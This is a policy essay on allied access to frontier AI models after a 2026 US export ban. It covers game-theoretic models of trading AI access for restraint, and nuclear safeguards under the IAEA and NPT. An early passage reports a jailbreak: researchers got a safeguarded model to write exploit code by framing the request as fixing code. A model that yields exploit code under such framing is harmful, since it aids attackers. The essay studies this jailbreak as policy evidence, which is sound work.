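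This case is stronger than most of its critics acknowledge. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities generally, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It launched Fable a week later, relying on safeguards that blocked far more than they needed to, and conceded that probably no model could resist every jailbreak.

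However, the evidence about this jailbreak points the other way. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research paper at the company's request, also thought that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. The prompt amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", which defenders routinely do.

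Critics objected to the choice of legal tool as much as to the evidence. Export controls work on goods with serial numbers, warehouses and delivery addresses. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, noted that a hosted model has none of these. Users can disguise their location cheaply, it said, and an American could forward the answers abroad. It added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 responded to the same technique and faced no such controls. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the ban kept the models from allies just when those allies were supposed to use them for cyber defence.

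Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. The administration said the ban was unrelated to the dispute, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the two. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Former officials focused mostly on what would replace the ban. Kate Koren, formerly of the Commerce Department, called the partial easing "a practical interim step" in a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, but said companies still had no settled way to release new models widely. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, wants Congress to legislate. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

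### How allies responded

Allied leaders reacted angrily. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said "we won't buy any models" that someone can switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, called it "another wake-up call".

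Their conduct changed much less. In the last week of June, with the ban still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. The EU kept asking for access to Mythos and accepted it when it came. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that in July the Commission published a plan that includes "structured mechanisms for secure access" to advanced models. It also mentions that French and German domestic intelligence services are replacing software from the American company Palantir with a European product, though those decisions were probably under way before June.

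Kerry counts about 135 government-funded national AI projects in 46 countries, but many must predate the ban. Published figures on foreign customers who left Anthropic because of the ban are hard to find.

Losses of this kind can take years to appear. Kerry ran the Commerce Department in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. The Obama administration responded with new safeguards and much more openness, but the EU's highest court later struck down two successive arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments would likely use American systems where possible and build around the rest. Cohere has an interest in this prediction because it sells an alternative, but the prediction fits what the EU has done so far.

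### Clauses for an access agreement

ENISA's arrangement was with Anthropic, and no company can promise that its government won't intervene. An agreement that protects an ally therefore needs the US government's signature as well. The UK government's *Agreement in the Form of an Exchange of Notes* (2020), in which the US and UK agreed on safeguards for American technology in space launches from Britain, is a partial precedent. The table sets out eight clauses for a similar agreement on models, with illustrative time periods.

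| Clause | What it would require | Would it have changed June 2026? | Would Washington have signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and uses | A list of approved organisations and tasks, covering foreign staff and later versions of the model | Yes, if the order had respected the list | Probably |
| Criteria for suspension | Published thresholds for how serious a weakness must be | Perhaps | Not in public |
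| Notice | 72 hours for approved users, except in an emergency | Hardly | Yes, with the exception |
| Continuity | An older model stays available to hospitals and utilities for a year | Hardly | Probably |
| Logging | The provider keeps records for 30 days and reports signs of misuse | It might have shortened the ban | Yes |
| Security duties | Vetted staff, protected accounts, prompt reports of breaches | No | Yes |
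| Disputes | A joint technical review within five days | It might have shortened the ban | Only if the findings were advisory |
| Exit | Time to move to another system, and deletion of the partner's data | No | Yes |

The clause on users would have done the most good. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. It could have kept some of them connected if there had been an agreed list of organisations whose vetted staff were approved regardless of nationality. The US government accepted much the same arrangement for American organisations two weeks later. Approval should also extend to successor models, since ENISA received Mythos 5 when a better version already existed. A deadline for decisions on new applicants would help too, because ENISA lost more time waiting after the ban than during it.

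Criteria for suspension are harder to write. Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can discover it. Anthropic says the June jailbreak added little ability and assisted few kinds of attack. But the jailbreak was a plain request to fix code, which takes little skill to make or think of, so it would score high on the other two criteria. Without a rule for combining the scores, the scale would not have settled the argument, but officials using it would have had to compare Fable with rival models, where their case was weakest. The administration keeps its own cyber benchmarks classified, so an ally could at best expect the criteria in a confidential annex.

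If a jailbreak is dangerous, three days' notice gives attackers three days to use it. That is a good reason to stop a public model at once, but a much weaker reason to cut off a vetted hospital or security agency without notice. The US government would insist on an emergency exception in either case, and would surely have invoked it on 12 June.

The June withdrawal was a mild test of continuity. Fable 5 had been available for three days, too short a time for a hospital to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. A ban on all of a company's models would be far worse if it came a year after a health service had built its records system around them. Washington could probably accept a promise to leave older models alone, since it left them alone in June without having promised to.

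Anthropic already required customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days, and a search of those records might have shown quickly whether anyone abroad had used the jailbreak. But the ally would be the one reluctant to accept logging, because a cyber agency's logs are so sensitive, so the agreement should send the American government reports of misuse and not the raw records. Requiring partners to secure their systems would have made little difference, because the suspected weakness was in Fable's safeguards.

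The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group that could resolve disputes over access before they spread. American and British government testers had both examined Fable before its release. Together they could have run Amazon's prompts on several rival models within days and reported the results to both governments. Washington might welcome the advice, but it would not let a joint panel overrule it, since it reserved the right to restore the ban when it lifted it.

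Washington gives up little by agreeing to an exit clause, and the clause is of little use to an ally with no alternative to American models. The EU's substitute in June was another American model, and that month the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Allies can bargain with their position in the chip industry, and the German Marshall Fund doubts that any export regime for frontier AI can work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. That could be enough to win some limits on suspension, but the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica while the ban was still in force, apparently without asking for any such limits.

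## Sharing in exchange for restraint: when the bargain holds

Allies usually get access to a frontier model in exchange for money and promises about security. A rival could offer restraint instead. It would stop working towards the most dangerous systems, and the leader would share part of what it had already built. States without nuclear weapons accepted a similar bargain when they gave up seeking them in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, with mixed results. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, worked out when two self-interested states would keep such a deal on AI with nobody to enforce it.

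### The model

Both states can do research, and one starts ahead. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, which is useful in its own right. At some level that neither state knows in advance, the stock yields "transformative AI", a breakthrough so large that the contest ends. Until then, each round has three steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident, which hurts both states.
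2. Both states see the results.
3. The state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share, from none to all of it.

The states split the benefit of knowledge they share, but the leader keeps the whole benefit of what only it knows, so it loses half of a discovery's value by sharing it. The first state to reach the breakthrough receives a reward in every later round, and the loser incurs a penalty.

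Without a deal, the two states race, although a laggard that falls far enough behind may drop out. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and the race resumes. The leader is certain to be first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

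When the everyday benefits of AI are small, a deal gets easier as the laggard falls further behind, because a distant laggard has little reason to go on. When those benefits are larger, even a laggard with no hope of winning keeps doing research to get them. The obstacle to a deal is then the leader, who may see no reason to share with a rival that can't catch up.

In one numerical example, Stafford and Trager gave each round of research a 40% chance of a discovery and each discovery a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The penalty for losing was four times the reward for winning. The deal held only when the laggard was two discoveries behind. When the gap was one discovery, the laggard preferred to race, and when it was three or more, the leader preferred to stop sharing. They call this the Goldilocks effect. When they cut the penalty to the same size as the reward, the deal failed at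 every gap because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share. High stakes can therefore make a deal possible, even though they are usually blamed for races.

### Why not just pay the laggard?

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail, even though it looks simpler than sharing technology. A leader that pays without sharing keeps pulling ahead, which weakens the laggard's threat to resume the race and, with it, the leader's reason to pay. Once the gap is wide enough, the leader can stop paying without prompting the laggard to race. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing just before that point. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying even earlier, and so on until the deal collapses in the first round. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

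Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the gap, and therefore the laggard's threat, constant. The advantage is greatest when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. For some values of the model's parameters, though, payments work where sharing fails.

Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. By the same logic, hosted access, like a payment, should do little to keep the laggard competitive, so the leader can eventually withdraw it without consequences.

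These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has two states that control research within their borders, and in its basic version each sees everything the other does. The two states agree on what counts as one unit of knowledge. Shared technology carries no risk of accidents for the recipient, nobody can sabotage a rival, and neither state can spend more on safety. Stafford and Trager found the conditions for the Goldilocks effect partly through numerical searches, and they draw no firm policy conclusions. They also leave out the welfare of the rest of the world.

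### A simpler example

The laggard's choice fits in one line. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. A laggard that races wins a prize V with probability p at cost c, so racing is worth pV − c. If it abstains, it gets access worth b, which it loses if it starts to race. It abstains as long as

b ≥ pV − c.

With V = 100, c = 15 and p = 0.2, racing is worth 5, so access worth 8 is enough to deter it. But if the laggard also learns enough from that access to raise p to 0.3, racing is worth 15 and the same offer fails. The offer holds only while p is at most (b + c)/V, which here is 0.23. A lower cost of racing also weakens the offer. If shared tools cut c from 15 to 12, the offer only just holds at p = 0.2.

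For the leader, suppose that the harm from losing the race is 100, the average harm from accidents caused by the laggard is 2, and the loss from sharing is 20, counting lost sales, extra security and lost advantage. Sharing is worthwhile if 100p + 2 is at least 20, so p must be at least 0.18.

| Laggard's chance of winning (p) | Value of racing to the laggard | Does access worth 8 deter it? | Cost of a race to the leader | Is sharing worth 20 to the leader? |
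|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −5 | It would not race anyway | 12 | No |
| 0.16 | 1 | Yes | 18 | No |
| 0.20 | 5 | Yes | 22 | Yes |
| 0.23 | 8 | Just | 25 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 15 | No | 32 | Yes |

The deal holds when p is between 0.18 and 0.23, a crude version of the Goldilocks effect. Payments can unravel here too. If the leader pulls ahead until p falls from 0.20 to 0.17, the leader no longer gains from the deal, and a laggard that expects this has a reason to race while its chances are still good.

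Fear of a common disaster can make up for a small b. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two competing firms would slow down without sharing anything. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and any firm that pushes AI beyond what that research can handle exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If racing raised both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advanced at 40% of top speed, keeping pace with safety would reduce profit growth by six percentage points. Both firms would then be better off pacing than racing if the constant risk of disaster were above about 6% a year. They might still race, because at intermediate levels of risk each firm does what it expects the other to do, so racing and pacing are both stable. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high.

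### What to share

A good thing to share is something the laggard would miss badly but that does little for its chances in a race. Weights do poorly on both counts. The laggard keeps them after it defects, so hardly any of their value counts towards b, and its engineers can study them and train them further. Knowledge of training methods has the same two faults. A leader can stop deliveries of new chips, but the laggard keeps the chips it already has and can use them to train a rival model.

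Hosted access to a narrow model, such as one for radiology or freight planning, suits this bargain much better. The provider can end it quickly, and the user learns little from it about building frontier models. A general-purpose model is harder to classify. Doctors can use it to summarise records, but engineers can use it to write training software and can train their own model on its answers.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) lists ways to limit what the leader gives away by sharing a general model. The leader could offer a model one to three generations old, run it slowly, cap the number of copies or monitor its use closely. All of these also make the access less valuable, and b includes only the value the laggard can't get elsewhere. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the proprietary frontier, so an American model a generation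 old might be worth almost nothing to China. That leaves a narrow range of models that China would want and the United States would be willing to share.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that both countries would benefit from sharing safety tests and safeguards, and that the next advances may well come from China. These are poor bargaining chips because a country can't take back a test once the other side has it, but that is no reason to withhold them. A convincing demonstration of danger might persuade a country that is behind that racing is more dangerous than it had thought. Better safeguards could have the opposite effect by making a race look less risky.

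### Why should the laggard believe it?

Suppose a leader would break its promise only once it was too late for the laggard to re-enter the race. If the laggard thinks the access will last with probability q, an offer of 8 is worth 8q. To beat the 5 it could expect from racing, q has to be above 0.625. Hosted access is a problem here because the leader can use the same switch to punish a cheating laggard or to cheat itself. The June 2026 cut-off, which hit allies that had broken no agreement, must have lowered other governments' estimates of q.

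Justen suggests several ways to make promises more believable:

- a record of keeping smaller promises about AI;
- inspections by an international body;
- a treaty;
- valuable assets in escrow, which a defector would forfeit;
- small steps that each side can reverse.

The last of these is closest to the logic of *The IAEA Solution*. China, for example, could halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke its promise. The threat to restart would still weaken over time, as engineers found other jobs and chips went out of date.

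All these methods may fail if the leader gets far enough ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The paper points out that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. An aggressive government could keep the promise only until it had that power. A sincere one could lose an election, or change its mind once domination became possible. Public promises normally bind leaders because voters and other states punish those who break them, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

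Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic cases. They argue that a rival is unlikely to be certain that overwhelming power is possible, or that the United States will gain it or would abuse it. The rival may need only enough reassurance to keep it from taking drastic action, and only until it expects to catch up.

The leader could also cheat without ending the arrangement. Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that copying a model for a rival costs almost nothing, but the leader could hand over an inferior version and secretly keep a better one. To address this, they propose a laboratory that both countries own.

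### Sharing benefits and sharing power

In Stafford and Trager's deal, the laggard accepts that it will lose the race and suffer the penalty for losing. A government that sees second place as a threat to its survival will also want protection after the breakthrough, which access to a medical model doesn't provide.

Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing passes on gains from AI without much change in the balance of power between giver and recipient, for example through money, monitored access to a model or help with health care. Power sharing strengthens the recipient enough to change that balance, for example through the weights of frontier models, offensive military technology or a veto over the release of new models. The line is blurry, and Justen notes that even money starts to look like power if the sums are very large and the giver can't take them back.

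Justen makes a strategic case to the US government for benefit sharing, which earlier writing had mostly treated as a form of aid. The precedent is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after 1945 and gained allies and markets. Washington could similarly use AI to draw states into a coalition with common safety rules, compensating them for the burden of regulation. It could also use AI to protect its lead. Rivals would receive defensive technology if they stopped the riskiest development and did not steal model weights, and key suppliers such as Taiwan would receive money and protection. A secure lead would give the United States time to slow down for safety work, if it chose to.

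Benefits may be enough to persuade most countries, which have almost no chance of winning a frontier race and so give up little by not competing. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop, since it could end up with little to show for a large sacrifice. The countries whose restraint matters most would therefore ask for the concessions that the United States least wants to make. Offers of this kind could also encourage countries to start racing in the hope of being rewarded for stopping. In the example above, a country that raises its chance of winning from 15% to 20% increases the compensation it would require from nothing to 5. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, add that sharing may narrow the gap and tempt a country that is behind into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

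In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a tougher version of this bargain, quoted in the critical essay *The Hopium Wars*. A coalition of democracies would seek military superiority through AI and offer the benefits to a widening circle of countries. Eventually its adversaries would do best to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". The coalition would first need to win a large lead, which might itself provoke those adversaries to race harder.

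The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* goes much further towards power sharing. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, American and Chinese companies would publish their algorithms and give access to their models, but keep the weights closed. China would accept because it was behind and had more to fear from an unrestrained race. Publishing algorithms should raise a laggard's p more than almost anything else, so the plan has to hold p down in other ways. Both countries would declare their computing power, and each would build new data centres where the other could seize them if the deal collapsed. The idea is that the owner would destroy the chips rather than lose them. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares publishing the algorithms with milder options, such as redacting some of the shared research, which would keep more secrets but leave the public less able to judge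 whether a system is safe.

Real diplomacy is far more modest. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Two months earlier, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026) had advised keeping export controls and access to American models out of such talks. Excluding them would make it easier to agree on technical risks, but would remove most of what the United States could offer in exchange for restraint.

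### Cheating, other players, private owners and falling costs

Secret research is the obvious way for a laggard to cheat. Stafford and Trager tested a version of their model in which the leader can't see the laggard's research unless an accident reveals it. The deal sometimes fails, but it holds if the breakthrough is probably far off or if accidents are likely or damaging, because secret research then isn't worth the expense. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, and the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. The deal can last, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

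They add that large-scale cheating would probably show up in hiring and purchases. That seems optimistic now that smuggled chips may account for about a third of China's AI computing power. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy also makes restraint harder when neither side has conceded the race. If a firm can hide new capabilities for longer, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

With more than two players, a deal with one can undermine a deal with another. Suppose two laggards each have a 20% chance of winning, and the leader's offer persuades the first to drop out. The second now faces less competition, and if its chance rises to 25%, racing is worth 10 to it and an offer of 8 is no longer enough. A second supplier also weakens the bargain, because access is worth less to a laggard that can get something similar elsewhere. One solution is to bind all states at once. *An International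 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all states halt dangerous development but keep their access to existing safe applications, with checks that rely on tracking chips. No state would need a separate offer, but the leader would have to stop as well.

Private ownership is a more serious problem than the model suggests. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a company from sharing a model, but making a company share one with a rival would be much harder. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that the company barred users in China and majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The costs and benefits also fall on different parties. In the example, the country gains 22 by avoiding a race, but the company bears much of the cost of 20, so the government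 would have to compensate it.

Justen thinks it is too early to rule out a close partnership between Washington and the companies. Patell and Guest argue that rivals may already assume one exists. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. Such an assumption helps explain why a rival would negotiate with Washington, but it doesn't give Washington control over what it promises. A deal with China also wouldn't stop American companies from racing one another.

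The hardest objection to answer is that falling costs let laggards catch up without any deal. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that American export controls pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. In the example, access worth 8 deters a laggard with a 20% chance of winning only if racing costs at least 12. If the cost falls to 5, the leader has to offer access worth 15.

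Still, matching last year's best model does not win the race. A given level of ability is getting cheaper to reach, but leading training runs are getting more expensive, and Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China may also value the prize less. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, is less central to leading Chinese developers' thinking. A lower V makes China easier to deter from racing for the breakthrough, though its interest in everyday uses of AI gives it a strong reason to keep doing research.

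If the danger lies in being first, the bargain could survive falling costs for some time. If it lies in reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a dangerous virus, more countries and companies will come within reach of it every year, and the leader would have to make a deal with each of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips, which would keep racing expensive for newcomers. The agreement would slow them down, but they would need fewer chips with every improvement in efficiency.

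## The nuclear record: Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have traded technology for restraint since the 1950s. Under the nuclear bargain, states that renounce atomic weapons and admit inspectors get help with reactors, medicine and other civilian uses. Proposals for AI borrow heavily from this bargain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the inspections.

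### How the bargain was built

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed giving an international authority a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear activities, from mining uranium to enriching it. Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations that June, with penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

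The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its weapons work and open its territory while the United States still had the only nuclear arsenal. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals will see any AI plan that locks in one country's lead the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure partly to excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. However, they found that leaders between 1944 and 1951 seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

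President Eisenhower made a less ambitious proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Britain and the Soviet Union had bombs by then, so the United States had less to gain from keeping civilian technology secret. Under his plan, the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for power, farming and medicine. The pool stayed small because suppliers preferred to make their own deals. The United States signed agreements with dozens of governments and provided many of them with research reactors, some of which ran on uranium enriched enough for a weapon.

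The IAEA opened in 1957 with what Belfield calls a dual mandate. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help is not used for military purposes. Its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Belfield finds this modest start encouraging because 178 of the UN's 193 members had joined the agency by 2024.

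The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, turned these separate deals into a general bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Article IV affirms members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of it. Article VI requires every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

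Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Nearly every country has since joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did. Of the five nuclear-armed members, four have cut their arsenals since the 1980s and China has enlarged its own. None has disarmed, and other members complain about this at the treaty's review conferences. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and May 2026 each broke down over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. Six months later, according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, members were still split over all three parts of the treaty's bargain, which are disarmament, non-proliferation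 and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. In a country without nuclear weapons, they work like this:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every facility that handles it.
2. Each operator records what arrives and leaves, and regularly measures what is actually there.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, so they can tell whether anyone moved material between visits.
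4. Inspectors return to check the accounts, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratory analysis.
5. The agency's staff compare the results with other evidence, such as satellite images, and report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit.
6. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can demand a remedy, suspend the agency's assistance and report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

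The accounting in step 2 comes down to one sum:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If the operator finds only 109.5 kg, the missing half kilogram could be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets a target for how soon it should detect the loss of that much material.

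| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if still in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if fresh, three months if in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Some physicists consider these thresholds too high, because a skilled designer could build a bomb with less material. At large plants, measurement error can exceed even the current thresholds. A plant that separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and could measure it only to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At such sites the agency has to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent inspections.

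The whole system is cheap, with the IAEA's regular budget at a little over €400 million a year, of which roughly €150 million goes to verification. The agency has around 2,500 staff, including fewer than 300 inspectors. A year's verification costs about a sixth of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a single leading AI training run in 2026. The cost is low partly because the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer, so inspectors spend most of their time in countries without nuclear weapons.

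### India, Iraq and North Korea

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully but accepted no inspections. It separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel and in May 1974 exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The main supplier governments, including France, which had not joined the NPT, then began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. Since 1992 it has generally required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, not only of the item sold. But in 2008 its members made an exception for India at Washington's urging. Export rules also did not address theft, through which Pakistan had obtained European designs for enriching uranium.

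Iraq violated the treaty while it was a party to it. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre and found the declared material in order, while scientists worked on enrichment in nearby buildings and at other sites that Iraq had not declared. The agency's checks on declared material had missed this work, and it discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave its inspectors much greater powers.

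The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must report much more, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more locations at 24 hours' notice or less and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary.

The IAEA's checks on nuclear material worked in North Korea, where inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following year, suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 with the reactors unfinished. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.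 The Security Council later encouraged suppliers to demand the right to take back equipment from countries that withdraw, but a country can still leave with three months' notice.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran has remained a member. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to IAEA figures in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran* (2026). Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) describes the stock as having no credible civilian justification. Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful.

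The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and the United States joined the campaign. As of November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

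Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, and inspectors have not entered any of the bombed sites since the attacks. The renewed war of February 2026 stopped inspections everywhere in the country until early June, when the agency returned to the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA acknowledged in its *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2026) that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", so it can no longer trace declared nuclear material from one check to the next. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), Bushehr was still the only place the agency had inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

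On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. After the previous referral, in 2006, the council passed a series of resolutions imposing sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China, which both voted against the referral, have vetoes. The older sanctions had already returned in September 2025, but they had not reopened the sites.

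Western governments cite the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran objects that inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran also worries about leaks, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran is still legally required to admit inspectors, but its fears are not unfounded.

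Many Iranian lawmakers want to leave the NPT, arguing that membership will "bring nothing but losses" (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). The foreign ministry says Iran will honour the treaty for as long as it remains a party (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026), which does not rule out withdrawal.

The Iranian case shows that even good accounting can do little alone. Just before the war, the agency knew the size of the most dangerous stock to a tenth of a kilogram, but it had no way to keep its inspectors in the country or protect the sites they were inspecting.

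### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India's test raised the suspicion that Atoms for Peace had helped countries build the weapons it was meant to discourage. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined this using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences such as military threats, he found that countries that had received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also felt threatened. Even help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, increased the likelihood. Trained people and working laboratories make a later weapons programme cheaper, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

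A companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009), used the same agreements to examine why suppliers help. Strategic interests, such as strengthening an ally, explained the pattern well, while concern about proliferation explained very little. AI suppliers may behave similarly. The first foreign organisations to get Anthropic's restricted models were mostly in countries friendly to the United States.

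Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the journal *International Security*. A main difficulty in the wider debate is that countries that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for civilian help, so an agreement may result from that ambition rather than cause it. Another is that counting agreements gives a student exchange the same weight as a large reactor. Kroenig's own research looked only at sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon design, supplies of weapons-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He found that countries receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

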